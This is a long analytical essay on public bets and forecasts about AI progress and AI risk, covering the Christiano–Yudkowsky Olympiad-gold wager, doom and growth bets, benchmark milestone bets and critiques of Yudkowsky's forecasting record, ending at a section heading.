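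A reader of Christiano's 2022 post turned this into a bet with play money. Each man starts with 1,000 units, and Christiano stakes 333 of his against 37 of Yudkowsky's. If there is a gold, Yudkowsky ends with 1,333 units and Christiano with 667, a ratio of two to one. If there isn't, Christiano ends with 1,037 and Yudkowsky with 963.

The wager was therefore likely to provide very little evidence. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, he would gain one bit 16% of the time and lose an eighth of a bit the rest of the time, for an average gain of about a twentieth of a bit. If Christiano's 8% was right, his average gain would be slightly smaller.

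Christiano's imagined set of eight questions, with his 4% for each event against Yudkowsky's 12%, would have done much better. If the events are independent, the possible results are:

| Events that happen, out of eight | Chance on Christiano's figures | Chance on Yudkowsky's figures | Whom the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 36% | Christiano, by 2.0 |
| One | 24% | 39% | Yudkowsky, by 1.6 |
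| Two or more | 4% | 25% | Yudkowsky, by 6.5 |

The eight questions combined would provide, on average, about half a bit of evidence in favor of whichever man was right, roughly ten times as much as the single wager. They would provide less if such events tend to happen together.

### How far onlookers should move

Christiano first wrote that anyone who had given the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold. A commenter replied that this was far too strong, because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. The commenter would change the relative weights by a factor of about 1.05 after a gold and 1.005 without one, with a larger shift for a gold in 2022 than in 2025. A factor of 1.05 is 0.07 bits, so Yudkowsky would need about fourteen such wins to gain one bit.

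The two figures can both be right because they measure different things. The full bit comes from comparing Yudkowsky's stated 16% chance of gold with Christiano's 8%. Onlookers mostly want to know whether Yudkowsky's general picture of AI predicts better than Christiano's, and the two pictures may imply nearly the same chance of gold. If they implied 12.3% and 11.7%, for example, a gold would favour Yudkowsky's picture by a factor of only 1.05. The rest of the gap between 16% and 8% would come from how each man happened to guess about Olympiad problems.

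Christiano largely accepted the objection. He explained that his ratios were right for someone who averages several experts' forecasts and reweights the experts after each result. But he thought onlookers had reason to update less, because they already have other evidence about both men, which may overlap with this result. The bet also compared a few hours of thought by each man, and neither had especially careful views. He moved the advice about weights to a footnote and agreed that it was unreasonable as a prescription, although he still counted a gold as one bit of evidence.

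Christiano's revision supports the commenter. If an afternoon with old exam papers could double his probability, a factor of two between his estimate and Yudkowsky's probably doesn't reflect a deep difference between their theories.

Still, 1.05 may be too low, because the wager did test Christiano's general sense of what is surprising in AI, and the result went against him. While discussing other possible bets with Yudkowsky, he said of such tests, "I don't think worldviews usually get falsified so much as modestly undermined."

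### What Christiano said he would change

Christiano also wrote in February 2022 about how a gold would change his beliefs about AI. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, because a gold would be direct evidence that powerful AI was possible sooner. He might raise his probability of a hard (abrupt) takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would also take the result as some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict. Christiano thought people understood AI well enough to have "the right to be surprised" by a gold, so a gold would probably mean his error bars were too narrow in general.

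The first change doubles the odds, and the second multiplies them by about 2.3. Christiano was thus prepared to move his own beliefs by at least as much as the credit he offered Yudkowsky. He gave gold an 8% chance, so his figures also imply that if no AI had won it, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 should have fallen from 25% to just under 24%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 28%.

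He expected to make smaller changes in the same direction if an AI won in only some of the four years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. That is what happened, so 40% and 50% are more than he had committed to.

Christiano also said what a gold wouldn't test. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so the result would provide little evidence about deep facts of intelligence. Theorem-proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, so the result would not test whether extrapolating trends works. Few people had invested in the field, so it would not test his claim that progress is continuous in crowded areas. And since proving theorems had little economic value, it would not show whether large investments in important industries come before an AI takeoff. Christiano called the wager mostly "a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never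 worked in.

These two lists are hard to reconcile. If a gold medal is weak evidence about crowded fields, on which Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff depends, it's odd that it should raise his probability of a hard takeoff by 20 percentage points. He explained that a gold would suggest that takeoff depends more on sociological facts and engineering effort, and less on the smooth improvement of ever-larger models. In that case, a capability might appear abruptly once somebody decides to pursue it. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how the gold is achieved.

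The events of 2025 don't fit the idea of a sudden jump well. By then, several companies were competing at Olympiad mathematics, and there were visible steps between the 2024 silver and the 2025 gold. Epoch AI notes that in May 2025 Google announced that Deep Think had solved a US Olympiad problem rated harder than any of the five that the winning models solved in July. Epoch AI concluded that the gold had more to do with reliability than with any new ability, since each model could submit only one answer per problem and left no logical gaps in five of them. Progress since 2021 was still very fast, but there wasn't much of a jump in the last year.

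Christiano doesn't seem to have said publicly whether he made the changes he announced. Yudkowsky told traders on Manifold that he expected he and Christiano would work out how their debate had settled, and that he hoped they would write it up, but they don't appear to have published an account.

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano remarked that public progress in mathematics was near his 90th percentile. This means he had given about a one in ten chance to progress at least that fast, which fits well with his 8% for gold. He thought his figure now looked low more because of this speed than because of any bias in his forecast. A forecaster with accurate error bars should see a result this extreme about one time in ten, so a single case can't show that Christiano's were too narrow.

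Much of any change of mind should also have come before the contest. A gold carries 3.6 bits of surprise for someone who gives it an 8% chance, as Christiano did, and 1.2 bits for someone who gives it 45%, as the Manifold market did three days before the exam. An onlooker who moved from Christiano's figure to the market's had therefore already absorbed about two thirds of the surprise.

### Other forecasters on the same question

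Yudkowsky's 16% was higher than most forecasts from late 2021 and 2022, but some people gave higher probabilities. One commenter on Christiano's post gave 30%, saying only that this was an intuition and that recent results looked like "the thin edge of a wedge". Early traders on Manifold gave even higher probabilities.

*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reproduces a series of crowd forecasts in which the median date for a gold moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later, then to 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. One likely reason for the large change in the first year is rapid progress on the MATH benchmark. A trader on Manifold linked to a June 2022 analysis which found that models had improved on it much faster than forecasters predicted. So Yudkowsky was ahead of the crowd in November 2021, but perhaps by less than a year.

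Some later bettors were bolder. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes one forecaster's even-odds bet from early 2023. Mikhail Samin, whose comment appears in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, had bet in 2023 that a gold by 2027 was more than 70% likely. He is also more than 70% confident that AI will kill everyone.

The most systematic comparison comes from a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 superforecasters and subject experts who took part between June and October 2022, and the 38 of their questions that had resolved by mid-2025. One question was when an AI would win Olympiad gold. Superforecasters gave the actual outcome a 2.3% probability and experts gave it 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters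 get right and wrong*.

Christiano therefore did about as well as the experts and considerably better than the superforecasters, even though they forecast several months after him. On this question, Christiano was right to expect to beat superforecasters, and Yudkowsky was right not to defer to them as he usually did.

The table shows how much credit each forecast earns relative to Christiano's.

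| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Credit relative to Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2.3% | −1.8 bits |
| Christiano | 8% | 0 |
| Metaculus, November 2021 | about 8% | about 0 |
| Experts in the 2022 tournament | 8.6% | +0.1 bits |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | +1 bit |
| Commenter on Christiano's post | 30% | +1.9 bits |
| Manifold, after early trading | 40% | +2.3 bits |

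The forecasts aren't perfectly comparable, because their wordings and dates differed slightly. Ranking forecasters on a single event that happened also favors whoever gave it the highest probability, so someone who gives 90% to every dramatic prediction would rank first. Only a longer list of questions would reveal that habit.

The tournament's slightly longer list of results points the same way. Besides the Olympiad, the Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts for three benchmarks: MATH, the broad exam-style test MMLU, and the reading comprehension test QuALITY. Superforecasters gave the actual results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% respectively, while experts gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Both groups underestimated AI all four times. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by a factor of about 65, or six bits. They aren't independent, but even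 a figure discounted for that would probably exceed the single bit from the wager.

The institute also asked whether accurate short-run forecasters held different views about long-run risks. It found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant. The accuracy scores covered hydrogen prices and carbon capture as well as AI, so they could hide a link between being right about AI and fearing it. But the results don't support inferring from Yudkowsky's win that he is also right about catastrophe.

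The institute also found that individual participants failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, which is mildly encouraging for Christiano's way of forecasting. They failed partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. A later post, *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation*, claims that such a method would have predicted the gold too. It starts from measurements by METR, a research group that rates AI models by how long the tasks they can complete take people. OpenAI's o3 could complete 20-minute tasks 80% of the time. The post counts nine months of progress, three since o3's release and six for the gap between a laboratory's best model and its public one. If the task length doubles every three months, it reaches 160 minutes, well beyond the average of 90 minutes that contestants have per problem.

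A reply warned that the phrase "was predictable" suggests the numbers were adjusted afterwards. The post shortened the doubling time from four months to three because answers in mathematics are easier to check, but this makes little difference, since four months still gives about 95 minutes. Removing the six-month gap has a larger effect, lowering the result to 40 minutes at most. The calculation also starts from a model released in 2025, so it couldn't have helped either man in 2021.

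### A gold won by general language models

Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had given a probability for how an AI would win, so neither can get credit in bits for the method. The method also surprised people who followed the subject closely. One trader on Manifold had expected the winner wouldn't be "just an LLM" (large language model). Greg Burnham, whose forecast a reader quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, had given Google's specialised AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold. After OpenAI's announcement he wrote that he hadn't expected language models to become this good at proofs so soon.

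Yudkowsky had thought theorem-proving might need a new trick, as Go had. AlphaProof, which searches for formal proofs, resembles the trick used in Go more than the winning models do, and it had fallen short of gold. But OpenAI's researchers also described a new idea behind their model. According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, Noam Brown said that Alexander Wei had taken up a research idea few people believed in, and his colleague Jerry Tworek said the company had needed a breakthrough.

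OpenAI hasn't shown outsiders enough to check its claim. A sceptical reader in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* would have expected the same performance just from training bigger models with more reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. If OpenAI is right, the win looks somewhat more like Yudkowsky's story of a decisive trick. If the reader is right, it looks more like Christiano's story of steady improvement.

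Yudkowsky had said that shocking headlines in 2023 and a win in 2024 wouldn't surprise him, and that timetable was only about a year early.

The Google and OpenAI models weren't the traditional theorem provers that Christiano had worried about, although a system that writes formal proofs solved the same five problems. Epoch AI reports that it belonged to Harmonic, a mathematical AI company. The winning models are closer to Christiano's forecast that developers would train powerful AI first to imitate people and then, with less feedback, on longer tasks. So he seems to have been more right about how companies would build capable AI than about what it could do by 2025.

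Christiano had also suggested two side bets. The first was on whether an AI that won gold would solve all six problems. He put the chance at only about 20% and guessed that Yudkowsky might say 50%. The winning models solved five, which would have favoured Christiano by a factor of 1.6 (0.80 / 0.50) and recovered about two thirds of the bit he lost. The second was on the method used if a model could solve at least three problems. Christiano gave a 50% chance that the best model would come from a fairly narrow class of algorithms, and he expected Yudkowsky to spread his probability more widely. But he didn't specify the class, and Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have taken up either bet.

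The method does affect the two larger changes that Christiano announced. A theorem prover that could do little except Olympiad problems would have been weak evidence about when AI might transform the economy. A general model that reasons in ordinary language is stronger evidence, at least if its skill carries over to work whose results are harder to check, as OpenAI claims. That is a reason to raise the probability of transformative AI by 2040 more than Christiano would have for the kind of win he had in mind. It gives little reason to expect a hard takeoff, because the models came from one of the most crowded fields in technology.

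## Bets on the end of the world and on explosive growth

A pessimist can't profit from an ordinary bet on human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay him if he won. The usual solution is for the person who doubts the catastrophe to pay at once, and for the pessimist to pay back a larger sum later if the world is still there. The economist Garett Jones, writing for Econlib (2012), called this "uninsurance", because the pessimist collects a premium up front and pays out only if the catastrophe doesn't happen. Jones thought somebody who received $1 might promise to pay back $2 in twelve years with collateral, or perhaps $4 without it.

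### Caplan's hundred dollars

Yudkowsky made a bet of this kind in January 2017 with the economist Bryan Caplan, who finds the worry about AI fanciful. Caplan (2017) paid him $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless unaligned AI has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms, the world hasn't ended if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface. Caplan also wins if somebody who controls an AI uses it to end the world on purpose. Neither man can argue that everyone is living in a simulation or being deceived by a hidden AI.

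Of the two, only Yudkowsky is an alignment researcher, and he warned readers not to treat the bet as "a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan had a perfect public betting record. So he asked Caplan to bet on the world surviving, jokingly hoping that Caplan's luck would hold. He acknowledged that people might draw conclusions from his feeling that survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for.

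The terms still imply a break-even probability. Let *p* be Yudkowsky's probability that the world ends before the debt falls due. Let *r* be the yearly interest rate, after inflation, at which he would swap money now for money in 2030 if he were sure of surviving. A debt of $200 due in 13 years costs him 200 / (1 + *r*)^13 in today's money if the world survives, and nothing if it ends. He gains if

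100 > (1 − *p*) × 200 / (1 + *r*)^13, which means *p* > 1 − (1 + *r*)^13 / 2.

At an interest rate of 2%, Yudkowsky gains if he puts the chance of doom above about 35%, or roughly 3.3% a year. The threshold falls to 17% at a rate of 4%, and to zero at 5.5%, because $100 invested at that rate would double by 2030. Caplan therefore described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. He thought higher rates were very unlikely, but far more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

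The calculation assumes that Yudkowsky spends the $100 before the world ends. Money he saves is no use to him if the world ends, and if the world survives, he has to add to his savings to repay Caplan (unless they earn more than 5.5%).

### Why the terms reveal so little

Caplan gets his money only if the world survives and Yudkowsky pays. Suppose Caplan thought there was a 20% chance that Yudkowsky would fail to pay in a surviving world. At 2% interest, the bet would then be worth taking only if he put the chance of doom below 19%, instead of below 35%. So someone who refuses to lend on these terms may fear the end of the world or may just doubt the borrower. One reader of Caplan suspected that Yudkowsky's reliability as a debtor was connected with his devotion to the idea of AI doom. Another thought the main uncertainty was whether both men would remember the bet in 2030 and bother to settle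 it.

Ordinary loans also make the bet harder to interpret. The economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since nobody will have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* makes the same point with a simpler example, in which receiving $100 now and paying $200 in ten years is a loan at 7.18% a year, with all the interest due at the end. If a bank would lend Yudkowsky $100 at 3% above inflation, he would owe about $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and he would still owe nothing if the world ended. The bank's offer is better whether he puts the chance of doom at 1% or 99%, so a pessimist who turns Caplan down may just be able to borrow at a lower rate elsewhere.

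In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) remarks that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy his final years, and thinks they would if they took their view seriously. That is a reasonable challenge to anyone who is nearly certain of doom within a few years. It has less force against someone who thinks the world has an even chance of surviving, because he may well have to repay the debt. Either kind of pessimist would also need to show a bank an income.

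A reader of Caplan's 2017 post described an older bet that is more directly about alignment. He paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates an unaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should expect to profit if he puts the chance of that outcome below 1%. He can't lose this bet just because AI takes longer than he expected, as he can his bet with Caplan.

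### Colbourn's ten thousand euros

The largest of these bets is between two people who are not alignment researchers. Vasco Grilo had given most of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but came to prefer animal welfare. Greg Colbourn is an investor who supports PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. Colbourn expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, within five years, and thought there was about a 90% chance it would bring doom.

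*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a bet in which Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028. Grilo estimated that shares would earn him 5% a year in the meantime, so for the bet to be worthwhile he needed to expect at least 60% of the repayment. That left a 40% allowance for extinction and default combined. He put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year, so almost all of the allowance was for default.

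Colbourn thought there was about a 50% chance that he would never have to repay, so his expected repayment was €10,000, the same as he received. He would gain only a little from the delay. Grilo noted that Colbourn's median date for extinction was slightly after January 2028, which meant he should expect a small loss. But Colbourn had other reasons to accept. He thought the money would do PauseAI more good in 2024 than twice as much would in 2028, he expected his risky investments to more than double if the world survived, and he wanted to show that he was serious. He had originally hoped to bet against someone who wanted AI to speed up.

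One commenter called it a bad bet even given Colbourn's own beliefs, because he could have borrowed €10,000 and repaid about €15,000. Colbourn answered that banks had refused him because he lacked a stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, but the rate might rise above 15%. At a steady 15% he would have owed only about €16,700 by January 2028, although he would have had to risk his collateral. The size of the bet shows that he is serious, but not how likely he thinks doom is, since publicity and PauseAI's needs could justify the bet even at a much lower probability of doom.

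In 2026 Colbourn also took Caplan's bet. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. All three contracts double the money, but over very different periods.

| Bet | Paid first | Repaid if the world survives | Time | Equivalent real interest rate | Chance of doom above which the borrower gains, at 2% interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
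| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% | 35% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3 years 8 months | 21% | 46% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | under 4 years | over 19% | about 46% |

Caplan thinks the 2026 terms are much better for him than the original ones. He adds that pessimists should think the opposite, because AI has developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected. None of the three debts is due yet.

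### Christiano's offer on growth

In February 2022, while discussing the Olympiad wager, Christiano offered Yudkowsky a bet on economic growth before the end of the world. He gave a 25% chance of four consecutive years before 2045 with real growth above 10% in each. Both men would have to find the output measure plausible and feel that the growth came from automation rather than something like a pandemic recovery. This condition is easier to meet than the four-year doubling he used to define a slow takeoff, since four years of 10% growth raise output by 46%.

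It was hard to define how Yudkowsky could win. Christiano proposed to concede once the end looked so close that there was no longer time for four such years. Signs of this would include growth of 50% in a single year after a year below 10%, or AI improving AI so quickly that a runaway had clearly begun. Christiano found this "kind of unsatisfying", because the conditions were somewhat arbitrary and Yudkowsky would get his winnings right before everything ended. Removing the 2045 deadline would have raised Christiano's probability but made it even harder for Yudkowsky to win.

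The deadline meant Yudkowsky could also win if the economy was still ordinary in 2045, which would be poor evidence for an abrupt takeoff. Christiano gave transformative AI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2040, so most of his 75% probability of no such growth must have come from worlds where AI was late. Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have named a probability. If he had given the growth a 5% chance, for example, seeing it would have favoured Christiano's view by five to one, and not seeing it would have favoured Yudkowsky's by less than 1.3 to one.

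Paying Yudkowsky first would let him enjoy his winnings, but interest rates would then matter again. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and lend, so borrowers must offer them more interest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish calculate that, in a standard economic model, real interest rates would be 31% instead of 3% if everyone were certain that growth was about to rise from 2% to 30% a year. At 31%, a promise to pay $200 in four years is worth about $68 today. Somebody who borrows on Caplan's terms can therefore profit from a boom in which nobody dies.

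Christiano also suggested easier questions, such as whether anyone would spend $1 billion on training a single model. He assumed he thought this much more likely than Yudkowsky did. But he expected any one result to undermine a worldview only modestly, so even a successful growth bet would have needed many others alongside it.

Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy who had questioned Yudkowsky about EfficientZero, later managed to agree a bet on growth with Caplan, a sceptic. Caplan gives the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, inflation-adjusted world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Ignoring differences in what money would be worth in each case, Karnofsky should expect to gain if he puts the combined chance of those two extremes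 above one in six. Quadrupling in 20 years takes average growth of about 7.2% a year.

Karnofsky is a funder and Caplan an economist, so this bet wasn't between alignment researchers either. Karnofsky could win through a boom, such as Christiano's gradual takeoff, or through a catastrophe that left enough people alive to settle the bet. The result will be evidence about whether AI changes the world economy dramatically by 2044, a question on which Christiano and Yudkowsky mostly agree with each other and disagree with Caplan.

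### Seven milestones for people with short timelines

Bettors can also avoid the problem of collecting by betting on events that should come well before any catastrophe. In April 2022 a post argued that AI had a better than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu replied with seven milestones in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They offered to bet at even odds that no more than one would happen before 2026, or at three-to-one odds in their favour that no more than one would happen before 2030.

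Two people accepted. Tomás B. took the 2026 version for $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 version, risking $1,500 to win $500, so to expect a profit he needed to be more than 75% confident that at least two milestones would be met. A commenter had suggested that Helm-Burger should receive the money first, as in Caplan's bet. Helm-Burger replied that he wasn't betting on a runaway AI by the deadline, only on "frightening progress towards one".

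Some readers said that the offer didn't contradict the post, since someone can give dangerous AI a 30% chance without giving two milestones a 75% chance. Barnett answered that the milestones fell far short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be imminent should find them much more likely than AGI. He soon had doubts about the list. After Google's Minerva model scored over 50% on MATH in June 2022, he looked through the problems and found many of them simple. The earlier record of 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, a small and already old model.

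| Milestone | Barnett's view in hindsight | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU | Guessing alone gives 25%, and scores were rising fast | Passed on average; less clear for every subject |
| A training run worth $1 billion at cloud prices, or using over 10^30 calculations | The existing trend would have reached it | No developer has confirmed one |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed little insight | Passed |
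| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in the APPS benchmark | Its tests could pass incorrect programs | Unclear |
| IMO gold, by Christiano's criteria | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty | Passed in July 2025 |
| A robot that loads and empties a dishwasher reliably at near-human speed | Probably still a sound forecast | Apparently not met |
| Tesla's self-driving system making under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime | Apparently not met |

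Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, within days of GPT-4's release, and Besiroglu on 23 December, both before the deadlines. Barnett doubted that GPT-4 had cleared 80% in every MMLU subject. They would have lost anyway, because MATH and the Olympiad gold were enough to decide both bets before the end of 2025. Barnett was surprised that so few people had accepted the bets, since anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen that the forecasts were poor.

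The losers were forecasters of AI progress, not alignment researchers. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan describes Barnett as a researcher of AI trends at Epoch AI and reports that Barnett later bet that AI would do well on Caplan's economics exams. Besiroglu also worked in forecasting before co-founding Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. At least one of the two winners did AI safety research and said he would spend the money on equipment for it.

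Barnett moved his median date for AI radically transforming human life from about 2070 to 2047. In *Updating my AI timelines* (2022), he wrote that he would weakly bet on transformative AI before 2039, barring coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes or a basic error in his thinking. But he still saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy. Besiroglu remained further from the pessimists. According to the description of *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a later podcast with him and his co-founder, both expect the economy to eventually double every year or two, but consider an intelligence explosion implausible and the whole "alignment" framing wrong.

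## The dispute over Yudkowsky's forecasting record

Anyone can look up what Barnett and Besiroglu forecast and see that they lost. Yudkowsky has seldom made forecasts that can be checked this way, though he often suggests that he sees AI progress coming before others do. In May 2022 a forecaster who posts as Jotto objected to this in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. He compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, adds that nobody can know when it will come, and takes credit whenever the market falls.

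Jotto set four conditions for a forecasting record. The forecasts must be registered in advance, worded clearly enough that people agree afterwards whether the event happened, given numerical probabilities, and numerous enough to rule out luck and selective memory. The Olympiad wager eventually met the first three, but it was a single forecast.

### What Yudkowsky said about Metaculus

Jotto was reacting to two of Yudkowsky's tweets about Metaculus forecasts of when a weak form of AGI would arrive. On 18 April 2022, after the forecast date had moved about five years closer, Yudkowsky wrote that being a slightly better Bayesian (someone who revises probabilities correctly on new evidence) means watching others update in "excruciatingly predictable directions". He wondered whether it would be saner to predict what the Metaculus forecast would be three years later. On 12 May, DeepMind announced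 Gato, a single model that could chat, play video games and control a robot arm, and the date moved about another five years closer. Yudkowsky wrote that the news hadn't changed his mind, and that people could have reached the conclusion without waiting for "an obvious whack on the head".

The principle behind the taunt is sound. A good forecast shouldn't drift in a predictable direction, because someone who expects to think next year that AI is closer should already think so now. But one of the Metaculus forecasters had a reasonable explanation for moving his date from 2034 to 2026. He had doubted that anybody would bother to combine language tasks and game-playing in one system, and he changed his mind when Gato did both.

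Yudkowsky replied under Jotto's post that with his April remark he had implicitly predicted another shortening within three years, and that one had come within a month. He called this a successful advance prediction, "if something of a meta one". A reader objected that if the date hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and everyone would have forgotten it. Another thought most Metaculus forecasters would have predicted the same thing, and gave an 80% chance of a further five-year fall within the next three years.

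Even a forecast with no bias would often fall that far. Suppose the date moves two and a half years earlier or later each quarter, with equal chances. There is then a 58% chance that it will be at least five years earlier than its starting point at some time within three years. Someone who had been certain of the fall would gain a factor of 1.7 (1 / 0.58), which is less than one bit. The speed of the second move was more surprising, but Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that.

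Yudkowsky seems to have been right about the direction in which the Metaculus community's forecast would move. The Metaculus forecaster recalled that the community's date had once been 2042, and a Metaculus list from July 2026 gives August 2028 for "weakly general AI". But the question had not resolved by then, and Yudkowsky never submitted his own forecast for comparison.

Yudkowsky had explained in December 2021 that he avoids dates because he considers naming particular years "cognitively harmful", fears that his stated probabilities would be stupider than his intuitions, and worries about the effect on people's mental health. He conceded only that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050. Jotto didn't believe the point about mental health, because Yudkowsky had been telling people for years that they were doomed. Jotto also said that forecasters get better at stating probabilities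 with practice, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock found, and asked how Yudkowsky could know whether his intuitions were any good without testing them. That question is hard to answer. Yudkowsky has no duty to publish dates, but without them he can't show that he predicts timing better than anyone else.

### The debate with Hanson in hindsight

In 2021 Yudkowsky told Christiano that events had favoured him over Hanson since their 2008 debate. He also claimed to have judged the importance of AGI better than early effective altruists outside his own circle (effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good).

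Yudkowsky credited two other people with bold, correct predictions. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind, had predicted that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, would work at all, and then that he could use it to master Go. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, had predicted that simply adding more layers would lead to GPT-2 and GPT-3, when the method might have stopped producing improvements. Yudkowsky cited no probabilities for any of these predictions.

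Some of Hanson's predictions look bad now. He expected AI to use CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing. He also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture. Large language models have since learned mostly from ordinary writing.

In the comments on Jotto's post, Christiano reviewed the old debate. He thought Yudkowsky had clearly been closer on AI's overall prospects and on whether general methods would beat specialised engineering. But Yudkowsky had imagined a small team taking over the world with what he called "a brain in a box in a basement". Christiano thought this looked even less likely in 2022, when AI projects cost billions of dollars. A commenter answered that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3. Christiano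 replied that neither model was anywhere near taking over the world. He later said the discussion mostly reinforced Jotto's point that people should make predictions if they want later events to change anyone's mind.

Yudkowsky therefore has a fair claim to have forecast some large questions better than Hanson. But Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky on those questions, so they are no reason to prefer Yudkowsky's forecasts to Christiano's. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether a small project could suddenly overtake the world, and the evidence so far favours Hanson's side of that debate.

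### Garfinkel's six examples

On 19 June 2022, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky had recently written that humanity's best hope was to "die with dignity", and Garfinkel worried that newcomers were accepting that doom was nearly certain on Yudkowsky's authority. Garfinkel himself put the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage. He argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He acknowledged that his examples were cherry-picked and that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better.

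| Yudkowsky's prediction or argument | Garfinkel's judgement | Main reply from critics |
|---|---|---|
| By 1999: nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and cause extinction by default | Clearly wrong | He was about 20 and has disowned his early writing |
| 2001: his small team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Clearly wrong | The original text called this "only a guess" that depended on funding |
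| 2008: a few people with little computing power could abruptly transform the world | Very likely wrong, but unsettled | Abrupt progress is still possible |
| Early 2010s: the case for AI risk was close to decisive | Overconfident, since the arguments had large gaps | The basic arguments were sound |
| Mid-2010s: "coherence arguments" strongly support the case for AI risk | An overrated argument | Garfinkel may have misread how Yudkowsky used it |
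| Up to 2022: he wrote as if he had a very good record | He hadn't acknowledged his misses | He had written at length about his early mistakes |

Only the first two were clearly failed predictions. The third is also a real forecast, and the enormous amounts of computing behind recent AI are evidence against it. But Garfinkel made it sound somewhat more extreme than it was. He wrote that Yudkowsky found it plausible for economic output to rise by 20 orders of magnitude in little more than a week, once the AI had developed nanotechnology. He mentioned only in a footnote that Yudkowsky expected it to take some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point first, and expected further large improvements between that point and nanotechnology.

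The fourth and fifth are mostly disagreements about arguments. Coherence arguments start from a theorem that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising some numerical measure of value. Shah had objected that the theorem is little help in predicting how an AI will behave, because almost any behaviour maximises some such measure. Garfinkel found the objection strong. A reader who disagrees with him won't count this as a mistake by Yudkowsky, and no event can settle the disagreement.

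One critic of the nanotechnology example compared it to digging up somebody's high-school essays. Yudkowsky says on his website that readers should treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Another reader answered that disowning a failed prediction doesn't remove it from the record. Garfinkel later added that very few people of that age found an organisation because they believe a technology will soon kill everyone, and that this belief closely resembled the one Yudkowsky now holds about AI. The resemblance makes the example relevant, though Yudkowsky may have learned a lot in the more than twenty years since.

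In the discussion that followed, Garfinkel explained how he had chosen his examples. Some years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing lists and come to think that Yudkowsky had been guided by a dramatic, overconfident belief at each stage of his career. For the essay, he used the examples that first came to mind, then realised he couldn't show they were representative. He called it a "significant oversight" not to have told readers this. He also conceded that he had given too little support for his conclusion about deference, and said he would qualify the coherence example or leave it out. But he still thought the record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

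Garfinkel's examples show that Yudkowsky's judgement is not close to infallible, but they don't show that it is worse than that of other people in the field. A list of failures doesn't establish how often someone fails, since a forecaster who was right 54 times out of 60 would also have six mistakes for a critic to list.

### Bensinger's charge of a double standard

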